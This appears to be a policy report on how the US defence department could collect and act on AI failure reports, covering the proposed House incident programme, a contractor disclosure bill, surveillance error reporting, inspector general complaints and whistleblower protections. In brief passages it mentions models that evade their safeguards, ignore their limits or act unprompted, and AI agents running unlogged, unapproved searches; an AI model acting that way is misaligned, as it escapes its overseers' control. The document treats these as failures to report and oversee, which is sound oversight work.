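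The definition, read literally, could produce far too many reports. A detector that labels 5,000 vehicles a day and meets its promised error rate of 2 percent makes 100 errors a day, and many of them could have led to harm. The secretary could prevent this by issuing regulations that ask for individual reports of new or dangerous errors and monthly counts of familiar ones. Nuclear units already keep most faults with a known diagnosis and remedy out of their urgent channel.

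A "covered AI vulnerability" is an exploitable weakness or systemic problem in an AI system or a related component that could have certain serious effects, such as creating a safety risk. An operator could therefore report a weakness before it causes an incident. Including related components is sensible because the problem is not always in the model.

**Mandatory reports.** The secretary would have to require "prompt" reporting of every incident and vulnerability to a designated official. Section 1501 does not define "prompt", but units must already report the most serious equipment deficiencies within 24 hours, so the secretary could adopt that limit. The section also does not specify who must report or which office the official would belong to. An official whose main job was to speed up the use of AI would have the same conflict of interest as a programme office that judges complaints about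 its own purchase.

The official would decide whether each case needed a response across the department, within one programme or only locally. For the first two, the official would coordinate any measures the secretary considered appropriate, such as retesting or limits on use. A department-wide case would also require a written corrective plan and confirmation that any protective measures in the plan were in place "before continued operational use".

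That last requirement is the strongest in the draft, since it could keep a faulty tool out of use until somebody made it safer. It also gives officials a reason to put a serious case in a lower category, where no such condition applies. Section 1501 would not let the operator appeal and, unlike the nuclear rules, would not require a second person to approve a downgrade. A plan with no protective measures might also pass, because the draft requires confirmation only of the measures "if any".

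Cases classed as local need regular review because together they may justify a programme-wide response, for example when five units each report a minor fault in the same model. The draft would require the official to standardise reports and analyse trends, which should help to catch such patterns. Another part of the draft would create a registry of versions and performance for AI on the department's shared platforms. Linking the registry to the incident reports would let an analyst see at once who else was running the faulty version.

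**Access to logs.** The programme would need a way to share logs, system data and information about the model promptly. This could help greatly with a model like Claude Gov, whose developer cannot see the prompts. But the section does not require anybody to keep logs for a minimum period, and it does not mention special access programmes, whose managers could still argue that the official's analysts had no need to know. The secretary should give a few analysts access in advance and tell every programme how long to keep its records.

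Military personnel, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors could report AI incidents through a protected process. The department could not punish anyone who reported in good faith "on the basis of that report alone", but a commander could still cite a skipped check in the logs as a separate reason for discipline. The ban covers only retaliation by the department, so it would not stop a contractor from dismissing its own employee for reporting. Existing whistleblower statutes might help some of these people.

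**Annual report.** From 2027 to 2031, the secretary would send the congressional defence committees the number of reports in each category, the main trends and the corrective action taken. The report would be unclassified, with a secret annex if necessary. It would not have to include how long corrections took or how much people had used each system. Without figures on use, Congress could not tell whether a rise in reported incidents meant that AI was getting worse, that more people were using it or that operators had become more willing to report.

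The draft does not require the official to reply to the person who reported or to inform the developer. But it requires the programme to draw on established safety reporting and lessons-learned systems, so the secretary could add both duties. The draft sets no start date for the programme, although the first annual report would be due in 2027.

### The proposal in Congress

The full House Armed Services Committee approved the defence bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, and MeriTalk listed the incident programme among the bill's technology provisions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the version the committee sent to the House floor, kept the programme and renumbered it as section 1502. The House passed the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Project On Government Oversight, which campaigns for government accountability.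 The bill probably still included the programme when it passed.

By contrast, the contents of the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill, *An original bill to authorize appropriations for fiscal year 2027* (U.S. Senate, 2026), include no AI incident programme. They do include insider threat reporting for large AI contractors, a study of how AI affects military skills, and a list of the components inside AI products. Another section concerns faster approval of cross-domain solutions, the devices that pass data between networks of different classification. Faster approval could make it easier to move a sanitised report off a secret network.

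An attempt to bring the Senate bill to the floor failed despite a vote of 50 to 46 in favour. In October the two chambers were still working from separate texts. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares their provisions on Asia. The House Armed Services Committee's page of bill texts, *FY27 NDAA Resources*, lists no agreed version. The incident programme is therefore still a proposal, and negotiators could drop it without a separate vote because only one chamber's bill appears to contain it.

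### Reports from contractors

The other main proposal, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, would have companies report to the Pentagon. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, put forward the bill, which covers AI contracts worth $100 million or more. The secretary would have 180 days to issue the regulations. The act's title resembles that of the contractor section in the Senate committee's bill, so much of the proposal may reach the final text through that section.

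| | House incident programme | Banks–Gillibrand bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | People inside the department, contractors and subcontractors | Large AI contractors |
| What they report | Incidents and weaknesses in development, testing or use | Security practices, security incidents, weaknesses and worrying model behaviour |
| Deadline | "Prompt" | 72 hours for a national security incident; seven days for a material weakness or worrying behaviour |
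| Regular duty | The secretary reports to Congress once a year | The company certifies its information at least every 90 days |

According to Vincent, companies would have to disclose who has access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt. Operators could seldom discover these things themselves. If a developer's tests showed that a model sometimes ignored its limits, the programme office could warn crews before they saw it happen.

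The seven-day limit starts when the company discovers that a problem is material, so a company that takes two months to reach that conclusion could still report on time. The certification may discourage such delays, since an executive would have to confirm every 90 days that the company's information was accurate and complete. The contract threshold would leave out many small suppliers. At least 21 companies worked with the 18th Airborne Corps on Maven, and a failure in a small company's detector can be as dangerous as one in a famous language model.

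The two proposals would work best together because some incidents can be visible only to the operator, such as a failure on a watch floor involving classified prompts, and others only to the developer, such as a theft from its offices. If the same official received both kinds of report, an analyst could connect a strange output in the field with a weakness the developer had recently disclosed.

### What contractors object to

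Wiley Rein, which advises defence contractors, called the House draft's definitions "incredibly broad" and noted that they cover undefined "harms". It thought the promise not to punish a report "alone" might protect contractors less than they hoped. It also suggested that companies might hesitate to share unfinished models if the department had to report every weakness in them.

The criticism of the definitions is fair, as the detector's 100 errors a day show. The worry about unfinished models is plausible but speculative, and *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* gives no example of a company that has held a model back for this reason. The department could reduce the problem by recording early test failures separately and promising not to use them when it awards contracts. It should still not exempt tests altogether. The Mark 14 torpedo passed tests that could not reveal its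 faults, and Anduril's drone boats failed in an exercise before anyone had to rely on them in combat.

Companies also want to protect their trade secrets. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) opposes separate clauses in both bills that would presume broad government rights in whatever a contractor delivers. To keep tighter control, a company would have to prove its case with clear and convincing evidence. The Chamber argues the department can already negotiate for the rights it needs. A company that agrees may resist handing over "model information" after an incident.

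Analysts can often avoid this dispute when they investigate a fault. To reproduce it, they need the exact model version, its settings and the inputs that triggered it. They can usually run the model on a government network without learning how the company trained it. If they need to know more, the contract can limit who sees the information and forbid other uses of it. The House draft would also require procedures to safeguard proprietary information in protected disclosures. Contractors could reasonably ask for the same safeguards for material the department demands from them.

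### When the list of failures becomes a target

A complete list of AI weaknesses would be very useful to an enemy. In 2015 Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, disclosed that an intruder had broken into a privileged user's account and read roughly 185 restricted entries in its list of software faults. Of these, 53 described severe security flaws. The user had apparently reused a password from another website. Mozilla believed that the intruder had used at least one of the flaws to attack Firefox users.

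Mozilla had already fixed 43 of the 53 flaws by the time the intruder learned of them, which greatly reduced the damage. A military list could stay dangerous for longer because retraining a model and approving the new version can take months. The harm from a theft would also be harder to limit, because the department might have to restrict tools during operations, whereas Mozilla could send Firefox users an update over the internet.

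Keeping reports apart is also dangerous, because an enemy who watches which vehicles American forces attack may notice a pattern that no single American crew can see. The Chamber of Commerce similarly argues that cyber attackers have to work harder when defenders share what they know. For AI failures, this holds only if warnings reach users without the list of failures reaching the enemy.

Security rules could easily keep the warning from users as well. Officials may classify the whole collection at Top Secret because of what its entries reveal together. The ambulance crew, working on a Secret network, could then submit a report but not search for similar ones.

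A better design would separate the warnings from the evidence. Units would keep the original images and logs, and the central record would hold a short description of the failure, the system version and the location of the evidence. A few analysts could search across programmes. Crews would see only the instructions for the versions they use, such as "check every vehicle label by eye". The programme office could remove an instruction when the fault was gone and move the entry to an offline archive.

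The analysts would still be an attractive target for spies, and a single analyst could betray the whole collection. The host can make theft harder by requiring two people to approve any large download and by checking unusual searches. It should also count the severe faults that remain uncorrected, since their number largely determines how much a thief could gain.

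## Taking a failure to overseers

A shared list of AI failures helps only if the officials who keep it act on it. If they don't, or if the programme office is itself the problem, someone outside the chain of command may have to step in. Agencies must report their own mistakes in secret systems to some overseers, so nobody has to take the risk of coming forward, but other overseers usually have to wait for a complaint.

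### Errors that agencies must report

The best-documented American example comes from surveillance. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from US communications companies. It lapsed on 12 June 2026. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that collection continues under a one-year certification approved in March by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works largely in secret. Some of the messages are between the foreign targets and Americans, so FBI staff must follow court-approved rules when they search the collected messages for an American's name or phone number.

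DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) describes how errors reached the court in the year to April 2025:

1. An FBI agent or analyst wrote a justification, got a lawyer's approval and ran the search, and the system logged it.
2. FBI auditors checked the logs every week and asked the user about anything that looked wrong.
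3. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division reviewed the same searches and decided which had broken the rules.
4. The division reported the violations to the court and to Congress.

The division reviewed 9,089 searches for information about Americans and found that 127, or 1.4 percent, broke the rules. Of these, 68 failed the main legal test, 37 of them only because somebody had mistyped a search term. FBI field offices reported only four more violations. Reviewers found almost all the known violations, which suggests that an AI programme would also learn more by checking its logs than by waiting for operators to report failures.

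Collecting errors in one place can also show that many have the same cause. PCLOB, the federal privacy and civil liberties board, notes that the FBI's error rate for all searches was 5.29 percent between December 2023 and May 2024. It would have been 1.61 percent without the mistakes of one analyst who had misunderstood the rules.

The National Security Agency (NSA) must report system faults as well as human errors. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *29th Semiannual Assessment of Compliance with Procedures and Guidelines* (2025) records one case from the second half of 2022 in which a system error caused the NSA to stop collecting on a target too late. The assessment became public only in July 2025, with many of the counts blacked out.

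Checking every search may have discouraged FBI staff from searching. FBI searches for information about Americans fell from 57,094 in the year to November 2023 to 5,518 in the following year. Witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that colleagues might be avoiding searches they ought to run, because of the paperwork, the repeated audits and a fear of punishment that some called "FISA jail". Nobody has studied the causes, and none of the witnesses who ran searches said they were reluctant themselves. But staff do have a reason not to report even a typing error, because the FBI immediately suspends access to the raw data for staff involved in a violation, according to ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026).

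### The search filter that nobody logged

The court learned of a technical fault through this system in August 2024. The National Security Division's lawyers cannot access the FBI's main search system, but they sometimes watch FBI staff use it during visits. They became concerned about a filter that let a user open a target's communications, choose a person from a list of the target's contacts and read that person's messages.

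The lawyers concluded that each use of the filter was a new search and had to meet all the usual rules. The system did not process it as a search, so it had not prompted users for a justification or a lawyer's approval, and it had kept no record. The users had no reason to think they were doing anything wrong.

The division promptly told the court what it had found, sent an update in December and reported its conclusions in early 2025. It also ordered the FBI to switch off the filter. The FBI changed the system so that it recorded each use as a search, and the division allowed the filter to be used again later that year.

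A similar process would suit many AI failures, because this one led to a repair without anyone having to prove misconduct. But the filter stayed in use for months after the lawyers learned of it, and nobody can now count the violations. The division thought most of the unrecorded searches would have met the main legal test, since each was narrower than a search the user had already made. According to an article in Just Security, the FBI's true compliance rate for 2024 and 2025 is unknown because the official figures leave these searches out.

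The problem may also affect more than one tool. The American Prospect (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the court has ordered intelligence agencies to re-engineer their filter tools. The ruling is secret, and EPIC, a privacy group, has sued to obtain it. An AI agent that gathers material for an analyst could create the same fault on a larger scale by running hundreds of searches that nobody logs or approves.

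### Error reports in defence intelligence and in Britain

Defense Department Directive 5148.13 requires staff to report "questionable intelligence activities", meaning those that may break a law or policy. They must also report "highly sensitive matters", which could call the propriety of intelligence work into question even if nobody has broken a rule. According to *DoD* (2017), a summary from the Federation of American Scientists, an oversight official reviews every allegation and reports to higher authorities each quarter. Agency heads may not act against employees or contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a questionable intelligence activity.

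GAO's *Defense Intelligence*, published in 2024, found that the department had not always reported these incidents on time. Inspections over five years had produced more than 100 findings and recommendations about how parts of the department ran their oversight programmes, so that total does not measure how many questionable activities took place.

In Britain the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees surveillance by intelligence agencies, police and other public bodies. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* defines a "relevant error" as a failure to comply with certain legal requirements, regardless of intent. An agency must report an error within ten working days of establishing that it happened, so a slow internal inquiry can delay the report without breaking the deadline. Unlike the FBI, British agencies seem to find most of their errors through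 their own staff. The commissioner's office wrote that staff reported the overwhelming majority promptly.

Technical faults have long counted as errors. The Interception of Communications Commissioner, an earlier British overseer, wrote in a report for 2013 that a single fault could have many consequences. An error is "serious" if it causes significant prejudice or harm to a person. According to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report*, inspectors investigated 11 potentially serious errors that year and the commissioner confirmed two. One involved a wrongful arrest and the other the seizure of migrants' phones.

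The commissioner praised a "healthy culture of self-reporting" in IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024*, but this culture has not always extended to MI5, the domestic security service. Computer Weekly's *MI5 slammed by watchdog* reports that MI5 knew of serious risks in its handling of intercepted data for at least a year before it told the commissioner. In a separate case about an informant, MI5 gave the commissioner information without checking it properly, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation*. An overseer that relies on self-reporting therefore also needs inspectors who can examine the records themselves.

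### How to make a complaint

An operator whose reports have produced no result can use the Defense Department hotline, which the department's inspector general runs. It accepts complaints about fraud, waste, abuse, mismanagement and threats to safety from military personnel, civilian employees, contractors and the public. The ordinary web form is for unclassified information only. The inspector general has separate forms on the Secret and Top Secret networks, so the ambulance crew could submit images that it could not attach to a deficiency report.

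Hotline staff may open an investigation, close the complaint or refer it to another office, which can be part of the organisation the complaint is about. An operator who fears such a referral should say so at the start and explain which officials have a conflict of interest.

People in intelligence agencies can also report a failure to an inspector general. Several agencies have their own. The Intelligence Community Inspector General covers programmes that are the responsibility of the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the country's 18 intelligence agencies.

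Employees and contractors of these agencies who want to take a classified complaint to Congress can use the "urgent concern" procedure. An urgent concern includes a serious or flagrant problem, an abuse, a violation of law or a deficiency in an intelligence activity, but not a disagreement about public policy. The procedure works like this:

1. The person submits the complaint to the appropriate inspector general. For the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, this can be the Defense Department's.
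2. The inspector general has 14 calendar days to decide whether it appears credible.
3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence or the head of the department. That official has seven calendar days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees and may add comments.
4. If the inspector general does not find it credible, or does not pass it on accurately, the person may contact the committees directly. They must first give notice through the inspector general and then follow official directions on how to make contact securely.

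A credible complaint should therefore reach Congress within 21 days. If the ambulance crew belonged to an ordinary combat unit, it would normally have to use the hotline instead. The crew could also write to any member of Congress, but would have to leave out classified details unless the recipient was authorized to receive them.

### Who may hear about a special access programme

The Defense Department's inspector general is supposed to keep staff trained for work on special access programmes, but an investigator may not have access to the operator's programme. As in the Crescent Edge procedure, the operator should call on a secure line without naming the programme, and ask for an investigator who has access.

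In Congress, the armed services and appropriations committees receive annual reports on the department's special access programmes. The Secretary of Defense can exempt an especially sensitive programme from these reports and inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. The committee aide who usually deals with complaints may then be unable to hear a complaint about that programme. The most sensitive intelligence may be shared only with the "Gang of Eight", which consists of the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees.

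To protect national security, the secretary can also stop the department's inspector general from investigating certain matters, such as sensitive operational plans. The inspector general must report this to Congress within 30 days. Congress would then know about the blocked inquiry, but it might still have to find out for itself what had gone wrong.

### Two complaints that stalled

In August 2019 an intelligence official complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. Michael Atkinson, the Intelligence Community Inspector General, found the complaint urgent and apparently credible. He sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, on 26 August, 14 days after receiving it.

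Maguire did not forward the complaint within seven days. The Justice Department advised that it was not an urgent concern because it was about the president's conduct, not an intelligence activity under the director's authority. Atkinson told the intelligence committees on 9 September that a complaint existed. The committees received it on 25 September, 44 days after the official filed it, and only after intense public pressure.

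ODNI's 2026 statement *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* accuses Atkinson of relying on second-hand evidence and biased witnesses. The statement is partisan, as its title suggests. The law did not require the official to have witnessed the events, and the committees could have weighed doubts about the evidence once they had the complaint.

In May 2025 somebody filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence. Associated Press' *Complaint accuses Gabbard of playing politics with intelligence, which spy agency rejects* reports an allegation that she withheld access to classified information for political reasons. The inspector general's office told lawmakers that this allegation did not appear credible. Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, had written to the complainant in June 2025 that the office "could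 not determine if the allegations appear credible", according to Nextgov's *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026).

The complainant could still go to Congress, but needed security guidance first, and months passed without it. *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* (Klepper, 2026) reports that the complainant's lawyer accused Gabbard of using a legal review as a pretext to withhold the complaint. Her office denied the accusation. The inspector general made the complaint available to the Gang of Eight on 2 February 2026, more than eight months after the complainant filed it. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), one reason given for the delay was that Gabbard's acting general counsel had not kept her informed.

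Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told reporters that the law required delivery within 21 days, according to Newsday. That is debatable, because the inspector general at the time had not found the complaint credible. Christopher Fox, who had since become inspector general, gave the sensitivity of the underlying intelligence as another reason for caution. KRDO reports that he called it the "most sensitive to date" in any such complaint and said officials would normally brief it only orally to the Gang of Eight. Fox also wrote that he would now probably find that the allegations were not an urgent concern.

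Fox may be right, but hardly anyone can check, because the intelligence is so secret. Either way, the person whose conduct was in question controlled a step the complainant needed to complete. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, a strong critic of Gabbard, also accuses her of placing someone in the inspector general's office who reported directly to her.

An agency head who has publicly championed an AI tool could delay a complaint about it in the same ways, by disputing that the failure is urgent or by not issuing the security guidance. An operator should therefore request the guidance in writing on the day they file, and have the inspector general record the date of the request. Congress could prevent an accused official from holding up the guidance by having someone else issue it.

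### Changes since January 2025

On 24 January 2025, President Trump fired 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Defense Department. According to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*, each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed explanation.

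Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had violated the Inspector General Act, which she called "obvious", as Spector reported for Reuters. She still refused to reinstate them, reasoning that being unable to work for 30 days was not irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). At an earlier hearing, she had worried that the president could put them on leave and then lawfully remove them, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. She put the case on hold until the Supreme Court ruled on Trump's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

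An inspector general considering an unwelcome investigation now knows that a president can break the rules on dismissal and that the courts might not reverse the firing. Some will investigate anyway, but an operator can't assume the office is as independent as the statute suggests.

On 30 September 2025 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered changes to the way the department handles complaints. Defense News (2025) describes the main ones:

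- Officials must assess whether a complaint is credible within seven days, then close it or open an investigation.
- They should use AI, with human oversight, to speed up the process.
- Every two weeks, investigators must send a written update to the complainant, the subject of the complaint and the subject's commander.
- Inspectors general must identify and manage people who repeatedly file frivolous or knowingly false complaints, or complaints without credible evidence.

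Hegseth said that people had "weaponized" the process and that it put "complainers, ideologues and poor performers in the driver's seat". Some current and former officials told Reuters that people do use complaints to settle scores, and an open investigation can hold up a promotion. The department's inspector general was then investigating Hegseth's own handling of classified material (ABC News, 2025), so he also had a personal interest in the subject.

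House Oversight Democrats objected that seven days might be too short for a fair assessment and that officials might treat an unfinished assessment as a finding against the complainant. They also warned that regular updates to the accused could lead to retaliation, pressure on witnesses and destruction of evidence. The Democrats are political opponents of Hegseth, but their objection to the updates is especially serious for AI, because some of the evidence may be logs that a programme office can delete.

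Reports conflict on whether people may still complain anonymously to the Pentagon's inspector general. The Daily Herald's *As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog* reports that Hegseth's memo orders the inspector general to identify everyone who complains. An official account from Air University links his remark "No more anonymous complaints" to a different memo, on discrimination complaints. An operator who needs anonymity should ask about the current rules before giving any details.

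Because of the seven-day limit, an operator should attach the strongest evidence to the first message and say which logs an investigator needs to preserve. An investigator could review the ambulance crew's saved images in an afternoon, but might need weeks to confirm an intermittent fault in an agent. If the department uses AI to help assess complaints, it should not use a developer's model on complaints about that developer's products.

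### When nobody has done anything wrong

Most AI failures involve no misconduct. The table considers whether each route would cover the ambulance detector's errors at dusk.

| Route | What it covers | Would the detector's errors qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 702 error reports | Breaches of surveillance rules | No, but an AI agent's unapproved searches could |
| Directive 5148.13 | Questionable intelligence activities and highly sensitive matters | Perhaps, if the detector is part of an intelligence activity and somebody has broken a rule or the errors are grave enough |
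| British error reports | Breaches of surveillance law | No, but software that intercepts the wrong person's calls could |
| Defense Department hotline | Fraud, waste, abuse, mismanagement and danger | Probably, if officials knew of the danger and did nothing |
| Urgent concern | Serious problems and deficiencies in intelligence activities | Perhaps, if an intelligence agency uses the detector |

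The urgent concern procedure looks promising, because a "deficiency" need not involve wrongdoing. But the Justice Department read the definition narrowly in 2019, and officials might say that a detector with a 2 percent error rate is working as documented. The hotline has a wider scope, but its staff will find it easier to investigate an official's decision than a neural network's mistakes.

Poor technology can fall outside the scope of an inquiry, as the FBI's search system did. Many witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that the system was "antiquated", "clunky" and "brittle". They said it was hard to modify and made compliance errors more likely. The inspector general published these complaints and said they deserved the FBI's attention, but did not examine the system itself, because Congress had asked for a review of compliance with the rules. The FBI plans to replace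 the system but has not set a precise date.

An operator can improve the chances of an investigation by describing what officials did after they learned of the fault. The crew might submit this over the Secret network:

> Detector 4.2 labels some ambulances as military trucks at dusk, so a crew that trusts the label could fire on an ambulance. We told the programme office on 3 March and again on 17 March, and it has our images under case 17. The office has not warned other crews or restricted the detector.

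An inspector general can check each of these statements without knowing why the detector fails. The complaint also gives a reason to act before anyone has found the cause. But it would be wrong to accuse the programme office of a cover-up just to get attention. The office may have been testing a correction, and a false accusation would make the technical evidence easier to dismiss.

### Who can judge the technology

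Overseers often lack the staff or access to investigate a technical fault themselves. The FBI unit that audited searches had three full-time employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen posts vacant. Its staff had backgrounds in auditing, finance and information technology, and the unit had no lawyer. The Justice Department's lawyers had the legal expertise, but they had to consult technical staff from the FBI, the agency they were checking, to understand the filter.

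Some overseers can get outside help. The surveillance court can appoint independent advisers with technical expertise, and IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2022* has a chapter on the commissioner's Technology Advisory Panel. The Defense Department's inspector general reviewed how officials managed Maven's contracts, but not whether the algorithms identified objects correctly.

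Inspectors general are well placed to find out whether a programme office tested an update, answered the reports it received and kept its logs. To judge the model's performance, they can hire independent specialists to run the operator's saved images through the exact version that failed. The specialists would need clearances and access to the programme. An inspector general who expects complaints about AI should arrange both before any arrive.

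## Legal protection for people who report

An operator who tells an inspector general that a programme office ignored a dangerous fault risks retaliation from senior people. American law forbids that retaliation only if it covers the person reporting, the recipient and the subject of the report. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) quotes a definition of whistleblowing as reporting wrongdoing "in a lawful manner to those who can correct the wrongdoing". An accurate and important report of an AI failure may fall outside that definition.

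### Who may tell whom about what

The relevant laws are in the U.S. Code, the collection of federal statutes. "10 USC 1034" means title 10, section 1034. In the table, "danger" means a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

| Person | Law | Whom they may tell | About what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service member | 10 USC 1034 | A member of Congress or an inspector general | Anything they may lawfully communicate |
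| | | The chain of command, military investigators and auditors | A breach of law or regulation, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, danger |
| Employee of a defence contractor | 10 USC 4701 | Members of Congress and committee staff, inspectors general, GAO, defence officials who oversee contracts, law enforcement, courts, company managers who deal with misconduct | Gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse or a breach of law connected with a contract; danger |
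| Intelligence employee or contractor | 50 USC 3234 | Responsible supervisors, the agency head, the Director of National Intelligence, inspectors general, the congressional intelligence committees | A breach of federal law or rules, mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, danger |
| Anyone above whose clearance is at risk | 50 USC 3341(j) | Responsible supervisors, the agency head, the Director of National Intelligence, inspectors general | Much the same as for intelligence staff |
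| Other civilian defence employee | 5 USC 2302 | Almost anyone if the information is unclassified and no statute forbids its release; otherwise mainly inspectors general and other designated officials | A breach of law or rules, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, danger |

Service members are protected when reporting on the widest range of subjects. The U.S. Code's *Protected communications; prohibition of retaliatory personnel actions* bars anyone from restricting their lawful communication with Congress or an inspector general. It also protects a member who is only preparing a complaint, or whose commander wrongly suspects them of preparing one. A soldier can therefore tell an inspector general that a language model is often wrong without first working out whether this amounts to mismanagement or danger. If the soldier tells only the company commander, protection depends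 on the subject of the report.

Contractors' staff are protected for reporting a narrower range of problems. *Contractor employees*, a section of the U.S. Code, protects reports to the defence officials who manage the contract, which suits AI failures well because a developer's engineer can warn the programme office directly. The company may not dismiss or demote the engineer for the report, even at a defence official's request, unless the official had the authority to order it and left the company no choice. The proposed AI incident programme would restrain only the department, not its contractors, so this older statute would fill part of that gap.

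The engineer cannot sign these rights away. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary confidentiality agreements can strongly deter people from reporting. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to promise never to criticise the company.

The contractor law excludes anything a contractor's employee learned while serving an intelligence agency, and any report about such an agency's activities. In 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over much of Maven, so an engineer who found a labelling fault in that work would have had to rely on the intelligence statute. An engineer who supports both an Army unit and an intelligence agency may have different rights when reporting the same fault, depending on where they noticed it.

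The U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* covers six named agencies, including the CIA and the NSA, and lets the president add others. It excludes the FBI, which has its own rules. In 2022 Congress removed the word "gross" before "mismanagement", which makes the law easier to use when reporting a badly run AI programme. The law also protects reports made aloud, off duty or as part of a person's normal job. The protection for reports made on the job helps testers and auditors, whose employers might otherwise argue that finding faults was just their job.

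### Proof and remedies

A contractor's employee must first show that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment, meaning it played some part. Evidence that the manager knew about the report and acted soon afterwards can be enough. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

The law on clearances begins with the same question but makes the agency's defence much easier. The agency only has to show that its account is more likely than not to be true (a "preponderance of the evidence"). The U.S. Code also requires whoever decides the case to give "the utmost deference" to the agency's view of the security threat.

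Suppose an analyst reports a faulty model and, two weeks later, managers accuse her of taking a phone into a secure room. The evidence suggests that they would probably have punished her for the phone even if she had not reported the model, but it leaves real doubt. If she works for a defence contractor and loses her job, she should win, because the contractor must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. If an agency revokes her clearance on the same evidence, she should lose, because the agency only has to show that it would probably have revoked it anyway.

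Service members also face a harder test than contractors' staff. Pentagon investigators ask whether the commander would have taken the same action without the report, and decide by a preponderance of the evidence. Because evaluations are largely a matter of opinion, a commander can often give another reason for the action.

The remedies differ too. For a contractor's employee, the steps are:

1. The employee complains to the inspector general within three years of the retaliation.
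2. The inspector general reports within 180 days, or up to 360 if the employee agrees.
3. The head of the agency has 30 days to order a remedy, such as reinstatement, back pay and legal costs, or to refuse one.
4. If the agency refuses or misses its deadline, the employee can sue the company and ask for a jury.

A service member cannot normally sue for damages and depends on the service secretary and a board that corrects military records. The board can remove a bad evaluation, but cannot easily make up for two years in which the member missed a promotion. Intelligence staff cannot take their case to a jury either. The president provides for enforcement within the executive branch, and a panel of inspectors general can review an agency's decision, but its recommendations do not bind the agency.

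Military law also makes retaliation a crime. U.S. Code title 10, section 932, applies to anyone under military law who wrongfully takes or threatens adverse action with the intent to punish or discourage a protected communication. Prosecutors have to prove that intent beyond reasonable doubt, so the offence is most useful when a commander has put the intent in writing.

### Why a clearance decision is so hard to contest

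An agency can end the career of someone who operates a secret AI system without dismissing them, by suspending the clearance they need to do the job. A contractor's employee may be even worse off, because the company can say that it had no unclassified work to offer and no choice in the matter.

American courts generally refuse to review security clearance decisions. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy had refused a clearance to a labourer at a submarine base, and the Supreme Court ruled that a civil service board could not examine whether the refusal was justified. Lower courts have since applied the ruling to claims of discrimination and retaliation. Jenner & Block's *Fifth Circuit Panel Holds It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction* describes how judges refused to hear claims from federal employees, and later from a contractor's former employee who alleged retaliation for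 reporting fraud. In *Lee v. Garland* (October 2024), an intelligence officer argued that the government had revoked his clearance because of his race, national origin and speech. FEDweek reports that the court would not hear even his constitutional claims.

The courts reason that they cannot tell whether a stated security reason is a pretext without judging whether it is a good one, and that the Constitution leaves that judgement to the president. Gilchrist (2017) disagrees, arguing that most of these cases, unlike battlefield decisions, are ordinary discrimination and retaliation disputes that judges are competent to decide. The government can answer that a clearance is a prediction about whether someone will protect secrets, and that a wrong prediction may lead to deaths. That is a good reason to let agencies suspend access quickly, but a much weaker reason to let the same agency decide,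 without outside review, whether it acted out of revenge.

Congress created an appeal within the executive branch, but it is slow. An agency may suspend a clearance for up to a year while it investigates, and the holder cannot appeal. The head of the agency can extend this by certifying that a longer suspension is necessary to prevent imminent harm. After a final decision, the holder has 90 days to appeal within the agency, an inspector general has 180 days to establish the facts, and the holder then has 60 days to appeal to the Director of National Intelligence. If everyone uses the full time, that comes to

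365 + 90 + 180 + 60 = 695 days,

or about 23 months, before counting the time the agency and the director take to decide. The statute tells agencies to let people keep their employment while they appeal, but only "to the extent practicable". Someone who wins can get their position back and up to $300,000 in compensation. No court may review the result.

The official guide *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances* tells people to complain to their own agency's inspector general, citing the presidential directive PPD-19. They should complain as soon as the agency suspends their clearance. The inspector general cannot restore the clearance, but can secure emails and logs from the time of the report while they still exist.

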